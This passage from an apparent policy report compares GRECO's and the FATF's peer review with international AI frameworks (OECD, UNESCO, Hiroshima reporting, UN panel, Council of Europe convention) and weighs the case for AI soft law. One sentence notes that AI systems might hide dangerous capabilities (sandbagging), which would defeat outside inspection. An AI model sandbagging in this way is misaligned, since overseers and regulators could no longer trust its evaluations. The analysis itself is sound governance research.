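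The four recommendations to the United Kingdom that are still outstanding would all affect ministers and the people around them. GRECO wants a central system for analysing corruption risks at the top of government, disclosure of meetings between ministers' political advisers and lobbyists, a register that includes in-house lobbyists, and a stronger body to control the jobs that former ministers take. The government had promised reform on the last recommendation but had taken no concrete step in more than seven years.

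Romania has completed its fourth-round recommendations on judges and prosecutors, and the five that remain all concern members of parliament. Across all states, 15.5 per cent of fourth-round recommendations on parliamentarians were unimplemented at the end of 2025, compared with 8.6 per cent for judges and 5.7 per cent for prosecutors. Parliamentarians have to vote for the rules that would bind them, but they can impose rules on prosecutors with little personal sacrifice. Similarly, prison services changed their own routines more readily than parliaments changed sentencing.

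The two-thirds threshold lets a state carry out the easier recommendations and escape further review of the rest. The United Kingdom had implemented eight of its 12 recommendations, exactly the share it needed, so GRECO closed the procedure. GRECO invited the government to send news of the other four, but the government no longer has to report on them.

Other procedures end because no steps remain. Wahl notes that GRECO ended Belgium's fourth-round procedure although the main issues in its 2014 evaluation remained unresolved. Belgium had reached the second addendum to the second compliance report, which ends the procedure under that round's rules. GRECO had closed its fourth-round monitoring of 36 countries by the end of 2025, but closure does not necessarily mean that a country complied. In the sixth round, GRECO will end every procedure after a third report and a concluding statement, regardless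 of the country's level of compliance.

### Less corruption?

GRECO grades states on whether they have the codes, registers and oversight bodies that should make corruption harder, not on how corrupt they are. These safeguards may work badly or not at all. Denmark usually comes at or near the top of international surveys of perceived honesty in government, yet it has left 11 of its 14 recommendations unimplemented. Danish officials may behave well without the rules GRECO recommends, or the surveys may miss corruption that those rules would expose. Either way, Denmark's low score is weak evidence that its ministers are more corrupt than Romania's.

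The grades do not measure GRECO's influence either. The United Kingdom changed its Ministerial Code in November 2024 so that the independent adviser on ministerial standards could open investigations without the prime minister's permission. GRECO welcomed the change, but it came four months after an election that the winning party had fought partly on promises about integrity. A House of Commons committee had also published a report criticising the secrecy of political advisers' meetings, which GRECO cited in support of its own recommendation. British politicians had domestic reasons for these reforms, and the grades do not show how much peer review contributed.

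### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

Peer review has stronger consequences when people outside government act on the results. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to set standards against money laundering, also makes nonbinding recommendations and sends experts to evaluate how countries carry them out. But it publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. The grey list is for those that have promised to fix them. The FATF calls on other countries to take countermeasures against those on the blacklist, which in 2021 were Iran and North Korea.

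Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions, but banks may decide that customers in the country are no longer worth the cost of extra checks, and investors may treat the list as a quick guide to risk. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) calls this market enforcement, in which banks and investors may restrict a country's access to capital, giving its government a reason to comply.

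In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was grey-listed. They used lasso, a machine learning technique that selects relevant control variables from many candidates, to separate the effect of listing from other influences such as interest rates and growth.

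A later study, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), estimated a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. It combined a similar method with a comparison of flows just before and after the FATF published its decisions. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

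For a country that produces $25 billion of goods and services in a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's figure would mean a loss of $1.9 billion in inflows, and Lagarda and Verastegui's would mean a loss of $325 million to $650 million. The studies measured slightly different effects, because Lagarda and Verastegui deliberately left out whatever banks had done in anticipation during the evaluation and counted only the additional effect of the formal listing.

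Kida and Paetzold cite a study of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 that found listing had little effect, and another that found listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments. Lagarda and Verastegui add that results in this field vary with the sample and with how researchers define listing. The effect of listing is hard to isolate because the FATF lists countries for having weak controls, which may deter investors anyway. The comparison around the publication date deals with this best, since a country's controls do not suddenly get worse on the day the FATF announces its decision. The evidence therefore suggests that listing itself has a real cost, probably closer to the lower estimate.

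Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. A list works as a threat mainly against governments that need foreign money, and it works because banks have their own reasons to avoid risky countries. No group like the banks is ready to punish a state that ignores GRECO or keeps four prisoners in a cell meant for two.

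A financial cost gives a government a reason to change its rules, but neither study measured whether governments did so or whether money laundering declined. Lagarda and Verastegui cite researchers who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance, in which they pay the cost without gaining much from the reforms. A government in a hurry to leave the list has a stronger reason to pass a law than to staff the agency that would enforce it. The FATF's new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will take almost six years, puts more weight on whether a country's controls work in practice, which may be harder to achieve than correct legislation.

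## International AI frameworks without enforcement

None of the main international frameworks on artificial intelligence grades its members on every recommendation, as GRECO does, or lists countries in a way that banks react to, as the FATF does. Four of them are nonbinding: the OECD's AI Principles, a recommendation from UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture), a reporting scheme that the G7 started, and a scientific panel and annual debate at the UN. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI will bind the states that ratify it, but its follow-up consists mainly of reports and meetings.

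| Framework | Who reports | Who checks | What becomes public | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Governments | OECD staff edit policy entries but do not grade states | A policy database and general reviews | Nothing |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Governments, about every four years | UNESCO staff compile the replies | Summaries, and assessments made jointly with governments | Nothing |
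| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Companies and other organisations, every year | OECD staff check that answers are complete, not that they are true | The full reports | Possible removal from a list |
| UN panel and Dialogue (2025) | Nobody | Nobody | The panel's report and the co-chairs' summary | No duty to fail |
| Framework Convention (2024, not in force in October 2026) | States that ratify | The other parties, at a conference | The conference will decide | Talks between the parties |

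### Policies that governments submit to the OECD

The OECD's member governments adopted the AI Principles in May 2019. Half of the text is about the people who build and run AI systems, who should respect human rights, let others understand how a system reached its results, keep it secure and answer for how it works. The other half advises governments on matters such as research funding and worker training. A revision in May 2024 added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

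The OECD AI Principles quickly gained support. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to them, and in June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. Agreement was easier because each government decides what the Principles require. One government could give its police facial recognition software and another could ban it, and both could argue that they were following the Principles.

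The 2019 text gave an OECD committee five years to report on how governments were implementing the Principles. Governments supply much of the evidence. Their contact points can add national policies to a public database, the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, and OECD analysts update the entries. The database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations and helps officials see how other countries have drafted laws. But the OECD does not grade states on compliance.

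The number of entries is a poor measure of influence. The OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry that a contact point added in May 2026, only describes UNESCO's text. The OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), an entry from the same month, summarises an assessment which found that Cambodia had no finished national AI strategy. A country could gain two entries by publishing an assessment and then a strategy, before any of its officials did anything differently.

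### State reports and readiness assessments at UNESCO

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is broader than the OECD Principles. Its 11 policy areas include gender, culture, the environment and health. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when its member states adopted the text. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

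States do not ratify a UNESCO recommendation. According to UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, a working document from the drafting stage, they are invited to apply it at home and to send periodic reports, generally every four years. Article VIII of UNESCO's constitution goes further and obliges members to report on what they have done about its recommendations. This duty is firmer than any under the Council of Europe's Statute, which only allows the ministers to ask for such information. But UNESCO cannot penalise a government that sends nothing, and governments that do reply are reporting on their own conduct, as they were when they answered the questionnaire on the European Prison Rules in 2011.

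The readiness assessments are more informative. UNESCO works with each government to assess the country's laws, institutions, economy, education and technical infrastructure using a standard set of questions, and publishes the results as a country report. In India, UNESCO's partners were the government's IndiaAI Mission and a law firm, and they consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. El Salvador's national AI agency cooperated on that country's assessment. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the assessment found the country's legal and institutional framework had strengthened its position in regional indicators.

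Working jointly may make a government more willing to accept criticism, but it also gives the government some influence over the wording. Unwelcome findings can still survive, as in the Cambodian assessment, which reported fragmented institutions as well as the missing strategy.

These assessments could help researchers measure effectiveness, because they record what a country had in place at a particular date. Hardly any penal standard has such a baseline. If UNESCO repeated the same questions in the same countries some years later, researchers could see which gaps governments had closed, though not why. The countries that agree to an assessment are probably those most interested in regulating AI, so a comparison with other countries would need to account for that.

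The evidence that laws have changed is weaker. UNESCO reports that in 2024 it helped 60 member states to integrate the Recommendation into their legislation and policies. That figure counts every state that received help, whether or not its laws changed. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports in its survey *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* that more than 70 states belong to a Group of Friends of the Recommendation, but joining such a group requires almost nothing of a government.

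Cambodia is a more concrete example. The AI network of the United Nations University (UNU), which takes the Recommendation as its guide, reports that it contributed to the country's national AI strategy for 2025–2030. If so, the Recommendation could plausibly have influenced national policy through people who follow it. To confirm this, a researcher would have to find wording or measures in the strategy that Cambodia would not have chosen without the Recommendation.

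A UNESCO report found that 31 per cent of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12 per cent offered structured training with comprehensive coverage, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. An evaluator who relied on the companies' claims would have put the rate at more than twice its real level. Ministries that describe their own AI policies have the same incentive to overstate.

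### Who answers the Hiroshima questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process is named after the G7 summit of May 2023. That year the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code recommends 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on them. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the governments then called on the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code. The OECD wrote a questionnaire and launched it in February 2025.

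Organisations rather than governments answer it, so it can reveal a change in state practice only indirectly. Japan, which started the process, included the Hiroshima principles in its voluntary guidelines for business in 2024. In this case a state acted on an international text, but it had proposed that text itself.

The OECD does less monitoring than the G7's request suggests. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not assess the substance. A disclaimer on the page where the reports appear goes further, stating that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit.

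Participants must report at least once a year. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list of participants, known as the HAIP Brand, if it stops reporting, ignores a request for more information, gives false information or acts contrary to its own report. None of the other nonbinding frameworks has even this sanction. But the OECD does not check whether answers are true, so it will usually learn of a false one only if an outsider, such as a journalist or former employee, exposes it.

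The first round produced 25 reports, and the 2026 round had produced 35 by 19 November. Sixteen of the first 25 organisations had reported again by then, counting an unnamed American entry that appears to be Google's. Amazon and SoftBank were among the nine that had not reported again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported both times, and Meta and xAI appear in neither round. Companies based in China are not eligible, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor its AI partnership and has not adhered to the Principles.

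When the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, it announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. By 19 November, only about 20 of them had a report on the site. Amazon, Mistral AI and the consulting firm Capgemini were among those that did not. Some may still report, since the OECD accepts reports all year, but it had asked for them by 1 September so that it could include them in its next analysis.

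Participation seems to depend a lot on which government is promoting the scheme. Japan had the most reports in the first round, with nine of the first 24, and France had none. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the launch took place in Paris, ten French organisations reported, more than from any other country. The total had stayed at 25 from the end of December 2025 until at least 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the AI policy campaign group CAIDP. Some organisations may have been waiting for the new questionnaire, which is shorter and simpler for small companies. Still, the French increase is decent evidence that a government can get companies to answer questions without a legal obligation, though not that the companies changed anything else.

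### What the company reports contain

The OECD (2025) analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito covered 20 reports from the first round and concluded that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. Organisations volunteered to take part and described their own practices, and there was no earlier round for comparison, so the finding is better evidence of what companies wanted to show than of a trend.

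An independent evaluation, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), was less positive. It drew on the 24 reports available by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people in the AI field and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as users of AI. Readers could not tell by comparing the answers which company tested its systems most carefully.

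The questionnaire was part of the problem. Many of its 39 questions asked whether an organisation did something, so companies could answer that they had a privacy policy without explaining what was in it. Most did not clearly distinguish measures they already used from those they planned. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Bogen and her colleagues also noticed that some developers under intense public scrutiny pointed to documents they had already published, although they could have answered in detail. If a company later edits one of those documents, readers cannot use the report to see what changed.

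The second version has different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI, which should make answers easier to compare. It doesn't solve the problem of verification. Bogen and her colleagues recommended that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was and what the auditor found. They also wanted more quantitative measures.

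Companies may resist having their reports ranked or scored. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations that had reported and found objections to a proposal to do this. GRECO's graded verdicts are useful because outsiders can count them, and companies may object to grades of their own for the same reason. Bogen and her colleagues expect a similar difficulty, since a company with gaps in its practices has little reason to support comparisons that would expose them.

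The evaluation found some benefits inside companies. Filling in the questionnaire can help staff clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps and collect policies that different departments had written separately. These are small changes in conduct, and they probably matter most in organisations with less developed procedures. But the evidence comes from participants, and companies that already cared about governance were more likely to volunteer.

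Even among the specialists who answered the survey, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the questionnaire had completed it. Like the drafters of the Council of Europe's tagging recommendation, these organisations knew the text better than anyone, but in this case most of them did not use it.

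Binding law also visibly influenced what companies wrote. Frank Hersey of the regulatory news service MLex notes in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (2025) that the first-round reports emphasised EU legislation as a source for companies' AI governance. A company that improved its risk management in 2025 may have done so to satisfy the EU and then described the result to the OECD. Readers can't separate the two influences using the reports, but the EU can fine a company, whereas the OECD's only sanction is to remove it from a list.

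Bogen and her colleagues suggest that states in the Hiroshima Friends Group, which has 57 countries and one region as members, count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. That would be a change in state practice, and procurement records would show whether it had happened.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN bodies ask even less of states. The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) by consensus in August. Under these terms, 40 experts sit on a scientific panel in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They synthesise existing research in one annual report that must be policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive". A Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a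 year, and its co-chairs write a summary. Neither body deals with military AI.

States do not report to the panel or the Dialogue, so researchers have no compliance to measure. Any influence would have to come from what officials learn there or from agreements that governments reach later.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue. According to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a story by China's state news agency, Xinhua, the findings cover seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel noted that governments need evidence before they regulate but may find that it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. One of its two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not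 cause catastrophic harm. Because the panel may not prescribe policy, it can do little more than issue such findings and warnings.

Whether governments will listen to the panel depends partly on how independent they think it is. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. He says that balance has made collective action possible on climate change and biodiversity, and warns that institutions that lose it wither. The panel's members are supposed to have scientific credibility because they serve in a personal capacity, and political legitimacy because the General Assembly appoints them.

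The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the digital policy project CADE, reports more than 3,000 attendees, with over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states. By either count, most of the UN's 193 members took part.

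The co-chairs' summary, published in September, identifies four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these include narrowing the gaps in computing power and skills between countries, and considering human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The countries' own statements suggest less agreement. The EJIL: Talk! article notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to international human rights law, whereas the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye and Japan did not mention them either.

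Omitting a subject does not imply opposition to it. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, whose purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the divergence matters to anyone citing the summary against a government, because the co-chairs wrote it themselves and a state can reply that it never agreed to the passage on human rights. Although the European Prison Rules are also nonbinding, governments negotiated the wording and could enter reservations.

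According to the EJIL: Talk! article, wider access to AI technology, a recurring theme in the statements, offers the best prospect of real commitments. The article reports that they contain little about where states might deal with AI as a risk to peace or security. China also aims to build alternative institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, so the UN may not remain the main forum even for countries that want one.

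Governments will have to agree on something more definite at the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations so that governments can agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. These understandings will feed into a UN review in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Even if governments agreed on a text, it would have no follow-up unless they added some.

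### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the only one of the five frameworks that creates legal duties for states regarding AI's effects on human rights. Parties must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address AI risks from other private companies, but may choose how. They do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security.

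The Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced that Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. The signatories are the EU, 15 member states of the Council of Europe and five other countries, including the United States and Japan. Signing does not make a state a party. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, and the treaty had no date for entry into force.

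The AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect about three months after that requirement is met. In more than two years it had received one, from the EU, which is not a member state. Four more signatories therefore have to ratify, including at least three member states. The anti-torture convention needed seven ratifications and was in force 14 months after it opened for signature.

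The EU's ratification probably changed little about how private companies use AI in Europe. The EU declared that it would apply the Convention to them through its AI Act, which it had adopted three months before the Convention opened for signature. Raustiala describes this kind of agreement, in which a party promises what it already does. Norway declared that it would apply the Convention's principles directly to private companies, which may require more of Norway, and Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". Neither country had ratified by late October.

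Once the treaty is in force, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties on what it has done within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference decides the format of the reports and can make recommendations on how to apply the treaty. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. There are no inspections, and people who think an AI system has violated their rights cannot complain to the conference, although they can still bring a case to the Strasbourg court under the European Convention on Human Rights. If the treaty took effect in spring 2027, the first reports might not be due until 2029.

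Domestic oversight may be the stronger check. The Convention requires parties to set up or designate effective bodies to oversee compliance, and in the Netherlands a national inspectorate discovered the errors in the OxRec risk tool. The Convention could matter a good deal if governments give these bodies enough staff and access, but a government could also assign the task to an office with no investigators and still report to Strasbourg that it had complied.

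Parties must also assess the risks of AI systems. In November 2024, the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted a method to help them do this, called HUDERIA. An authority that uses it considers the setting in which a system will operate, consults the people it may affect, judges how likely and how serious the harms are, and plans how to reduce them. Applying HUDERIA to OxRec before its introduction could have raised the question of whether a model built on data from Swedish prisoners suited Dutch suspects. But HUDERIA is nonbinding, and a state can meet its duty under the Convention with another method. How thoroughly a state assesses risks is largely left to soft guidance.

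### One definition in four texts

The OECD's clearest influence on binding law is its definition of an AI system. The current version, which the OECD's council adopted in November 2023, describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Convention, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's recommendation on AI in prisons all use nearly the same words.

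| Text | Date adopted | Outputs and their surroundings | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, revised definition | November 2023 | "can influence" | Separate sentence on how systems vary |
| Framework Convention | May 2024 | "may influence" | Separate sentence |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | "can influence" | Part of the main definition |
| CM/Rec(2024)5 | October 2024 | "may influence" | Separate sentence |

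The Council of Europe's prison recommendation uses "may", as the Convention does, where the OECD and EU texts use "can". Its drafters therefore probably took the wording from the Convention, even though the preamble cites the OECD's text. The decision to hold the recommendation back until the Convention was complete also fits this explanation.

The EU's borrowing is easier to document. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal defined AI partly by a list of techniques, including machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical methods. During the negotiations, the EU dropped the list and adopted the OECD's idea of a system that infers how to produce its output. In recital 12 of the Act, the legislators explain that the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. A binding law thus shares distinctive wording with a nonbinding text, with international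 alignment as a stated reason. Denmark's note on the changes that the European Prison Rules caused in its regulations is one of the few pieces of penal evidence as good as this.

The influence ran in both directions. The OECD revised its definition while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and 22 of the OECD's 38 members are EU states, so to some extent the same governments agreed on the same words in two places. The OECD probably contributed by bringing in the United States, Japan and others, so that the EU's definition would match what its trading partners had accepted.

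Definitions are also easy to copy because a state can adopt one without hiring, training or paying anyone. The EU could use the OECD's definition without endorsing its advice on accountability or transparency, and the duties in the AI Act came from the EU's own negotiations.

Still, the definition matters in practice because it determines which software a law covers. The Dutch justice inspectorate relied on the AI Act's version when it decided that OxRec was AI and that three older risk tools were not. Under the Commission's 2021 list, which included expert systems and other logic-based methods, the older tools might have counted as AI too. The OECD's wording thus affected a dispute about particular tools in one service, but only through a binding law and a national inspectorate.

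It did not change how probation officers used OxRec. The services suspended the tool because programmers had swapped two formulas, entered a wrong weight and relied on a model that suited Dutch offenders poorly. Those faults would have been just as serious if nobody had called the tool AI.

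## How far the prison record applies to AI

Neither the European Prison Rules nor the OECD's AI Principles bind any state, but a prison service that ignores the Rules may have to answer to inspectors and judges who use them. The table compares the two fields on six features that could help a nonbinding standard influence governments.

| Feature | Prisons | AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Uneven: two hours of human contact a day for separated prisoners, but no common limit on solitary confinement | Mostly general principles, plus a shared definition of AI |
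| Right of access for inspectors | Yes, under the anti-torture treaty | None at international level |
| Published findings | Inspectors' reports, if the government agrees, as most do | Companies' reports on themselves, and UNESCO assessments written with governments |
| Graded follow-up | None (GRECO grades states, but on corruption) | None |
| A court able to harden the standard | The Strasbourg court | The Strasbourg court, but only in Europe and only if an AI system may have violated a human right |
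| Officials who meet regularly | Prison and probation officials, every year, on the same subject | Ministers and diplomats, in several forums with changing agendas |

The two fields differ less in wording than one might expect, since the tagging recommendation was as vague as most AI texts. Neither field has graded follow-up, so the prison record cannot show what grading would do for AI. The clearest difference is that prisons receive independent visits. Without them, there would be no independent findings to publish, and the Strasbourg court would have much less evidence about what happens in cells.

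Officials who work on AI meet at least as often as prison officials do. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted ministerial declaration on digital and technology* (2026) reports that the G7's digital ministers adopted a declaration in Paris on 29 May 2026. But their priorities change quickly. *Position* (2026), an article on the difficulty of verifying AI safety claims, notes that the main theme of the international AI summits changed from "Safety" at Bletchley in 2023 to "Action" in Paris in 2025 and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026. The penological council, by contrast, works on prisons every year, so a government that blocks a rule in one revision can expect to discuss it again in the next.

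### Where prisons and AI differ

States run most prisons, so a minister who accepts a prison standard usually employs the people who must carry it out. But private companies build most advanced AI, and a government that endorses an AI principle has to legislate, attach conditions to its contracts or persuade companies before anything changes. Soft law is weaker when a government needs others to act, as it was with overcrowding, which depends more on judges and parliaments than on prison services. The prison record does, however, apply almost directly to AI that the state itself uses in probation, policing or welfare, because the agency that buys a risk tool can change how its staff use it. A government also has some control over companies as their customer, as the tagging contracts in England and Wales showed.

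AI also changes much faster than prisons do. The Council of Europe has issued four versions of its prison rules since 1973. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, according to *Published company policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Soft law is more useful when change is this fast, because states can revise a text without ratifying the changes. But nonbinding texts can be slow to write. The recommendation on AI in prisons took about five years, while the EU adopted its AI Act just over three years after proposing it.

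Court rulings are a weaker way to make soft law binding for AI than for prisons, because AI changes faster. The Strasbourg court gave its final judgment on Yusuf Salduz's police interview seven years after his arrest. A court that slow could still establish a lasting principle, such as a right to have a person review an automated decision, but a technical limit would probably be obsolete by the time of the judgment.

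Prison inspectors can measure a cell and talk in private to the people held in it. To inspect an advanced AI model before its release, inspectors would need access to the system, the test results and the staff, which a company can refuse unless the law requires it. AI systems might also conceal dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out. Prisons prepare for visits too, but that does not hide overcrowding. Soft law is therefore weaker for advanced AI, because outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone follows it. Simple tools can be easier to inspect than a prison. The Dutch inspectorate tested the risk tool OxRec on every possible combination of inputs, while prison inspectors see only part of what happens in a prison.

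The last difference is rivalry between states. A country that restrains its AI companies may fear that others will overtake it, a risk it does not face when it treats its prisoners better. Companies have the same fear. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that each can verify. A nonbinding text without inspections cannot assure anyone that rivals are complying, so soft law is weaker for any standard that would make a state lose its lead.

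Soft law can be more useful when states are rivals, because it can keep them in the same forum. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, records that China declined to sign the 2024 Seoul summit declaration but signed the Paris declaration the following year. A state can join, leave and rejoin such a process with few consequences. But the wording is usually vaguer, because rivals will agree only to terms that neither side minds.

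### The case for soft law on new technology

Technology often changes faster than legislation, a mismatch that lawyers call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is one of the best-known advocates of soft law as a response. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he concedes that soft law is inherently imperfect because governments cannot directly enforce it. He still expects it to fill the gap in AI governance, at least in the short term. His definition of soft law includes private standards, professional guidelines and companies' codes of conduct as well as texts that states endorse.

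The argument for soft law is strongest when it is compared with the alternative, which for AI is often no common rule at all. The Council of Europe's AI convention had one ratification by late October 2026, while the OECD's Principles have 47 adherents, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Any organisation can start a soft-law programme and correct its mistakes without asking a parliament. Legislators can learn from the results before they fix a rule that may last for decades. The EU did something similar when it borrowed the OECD's definition of AI.

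In *Soft law 2.0*, Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez argue that a programme cannot rely on companies' goodwill and needs incentives, such as making compliance a condition of insurance or a research grant. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of stem cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who show that they follow agreed standards. Most scientists need to publish, so the journals can enforce standards that are not legally binding. Banks that avoid countries on the FATF's grey list have a similar effect.

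Gutierrez and Marchant also carried out what was then the largest review of AI soft law. They found 634 programmes from more than 60 countries and regions, published by the end of 2019, that set expectations for AI but that governments could not directly enforce. Of these, 344 (54 per cent) were recommendations or strategies, 158 (25 per cent) were sets of principles, and only 12 were voluntary moratoria or bans. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, also by Gutierrez and Marchant, reports that about 90 per cent dated from 2017 to 2019 and that governments created 36 per cent.

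These numbers support the claim that soft law can appear quickly and in many places, but they do not show that it works. Only about 30 per cent of the programmes publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation, and Gutierrez and Marchant counted internal measures such as staff training and committees as well as third-party checks. Some organisations may have had arrangements that they did not publish. The review recorded what the texts contained and did not test whether anyone had changed their conduct. It also ended before UNESCO's Recommendation, the Hiroshima process and the Seoul summit. Gutierrez and Marchant concluded that programmes should include incentives and implementation mechanisms from the start, because otherwise nobody may carry them out.

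The number of programmes is a problem because a company that dislikes one standard can adopt another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a later collection of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies and warns that soft-law efforts overlap and compete. On prisons, the anti-torture committee, the Strasbourg court and the drafters of the prison rules cite one another, so a government has fewer texts to choose from.

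### The case against it

Critics' first objection is that the duties are vague. In the Seoul commitments, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, several AI companies agreed in 2024 to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders. A company can always argue that it has been transparent enough. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most companies' policies on pausing development. Such wording may be reasonable when nobody knows which safety measures will work, but it prevents outsiders from showing that a company has broken a commitment.

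A related charge is that organisations make these promises to protect their reputations. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) describes the concern about "ethics washing", in which organisations adopt nonbinding principles for appearance while harmful uses continue. Organisations do have this incentive, because they gain credit when they sign and take on the burden only if they keep the promise. Yet a public promise also gives critics something to cite. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

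The most serious objection to soft law is that it delays binding rules. The primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) observes that many organisations have used their own guidance as an argument against legislation. Gutierrez and Marchant present partly the same fact as a strength. They count the wish to avoid stricter law among the incentives for compliance, and their example is the video game industry, which created its age-rating system to keep the government out. Both views can be right, because a voluntary scheme that solves the problem makes legislation unnecessary, while one that fails may still give companies several years without binding rules.

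The dispute therefore depends on whether governments check the results and legislate when a scheme fails. The United States had that chance after 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, which were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Apple joined them in 2024. President Biden's order on AI was later rescinded, while the commitments stayed in place. This does not prove that the commitments delayed regulation, since a different administration might have dropped the order anyway. The EU and California passed laws while voluntary schemes were running, so soft law does not always prevent legislation.

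### Did AI companies keep their promises?

The promises that companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024 share the main weakness of soft law, since no authority could punish a company for breaking them. They are not strictly soft law, because states adopt soft law.

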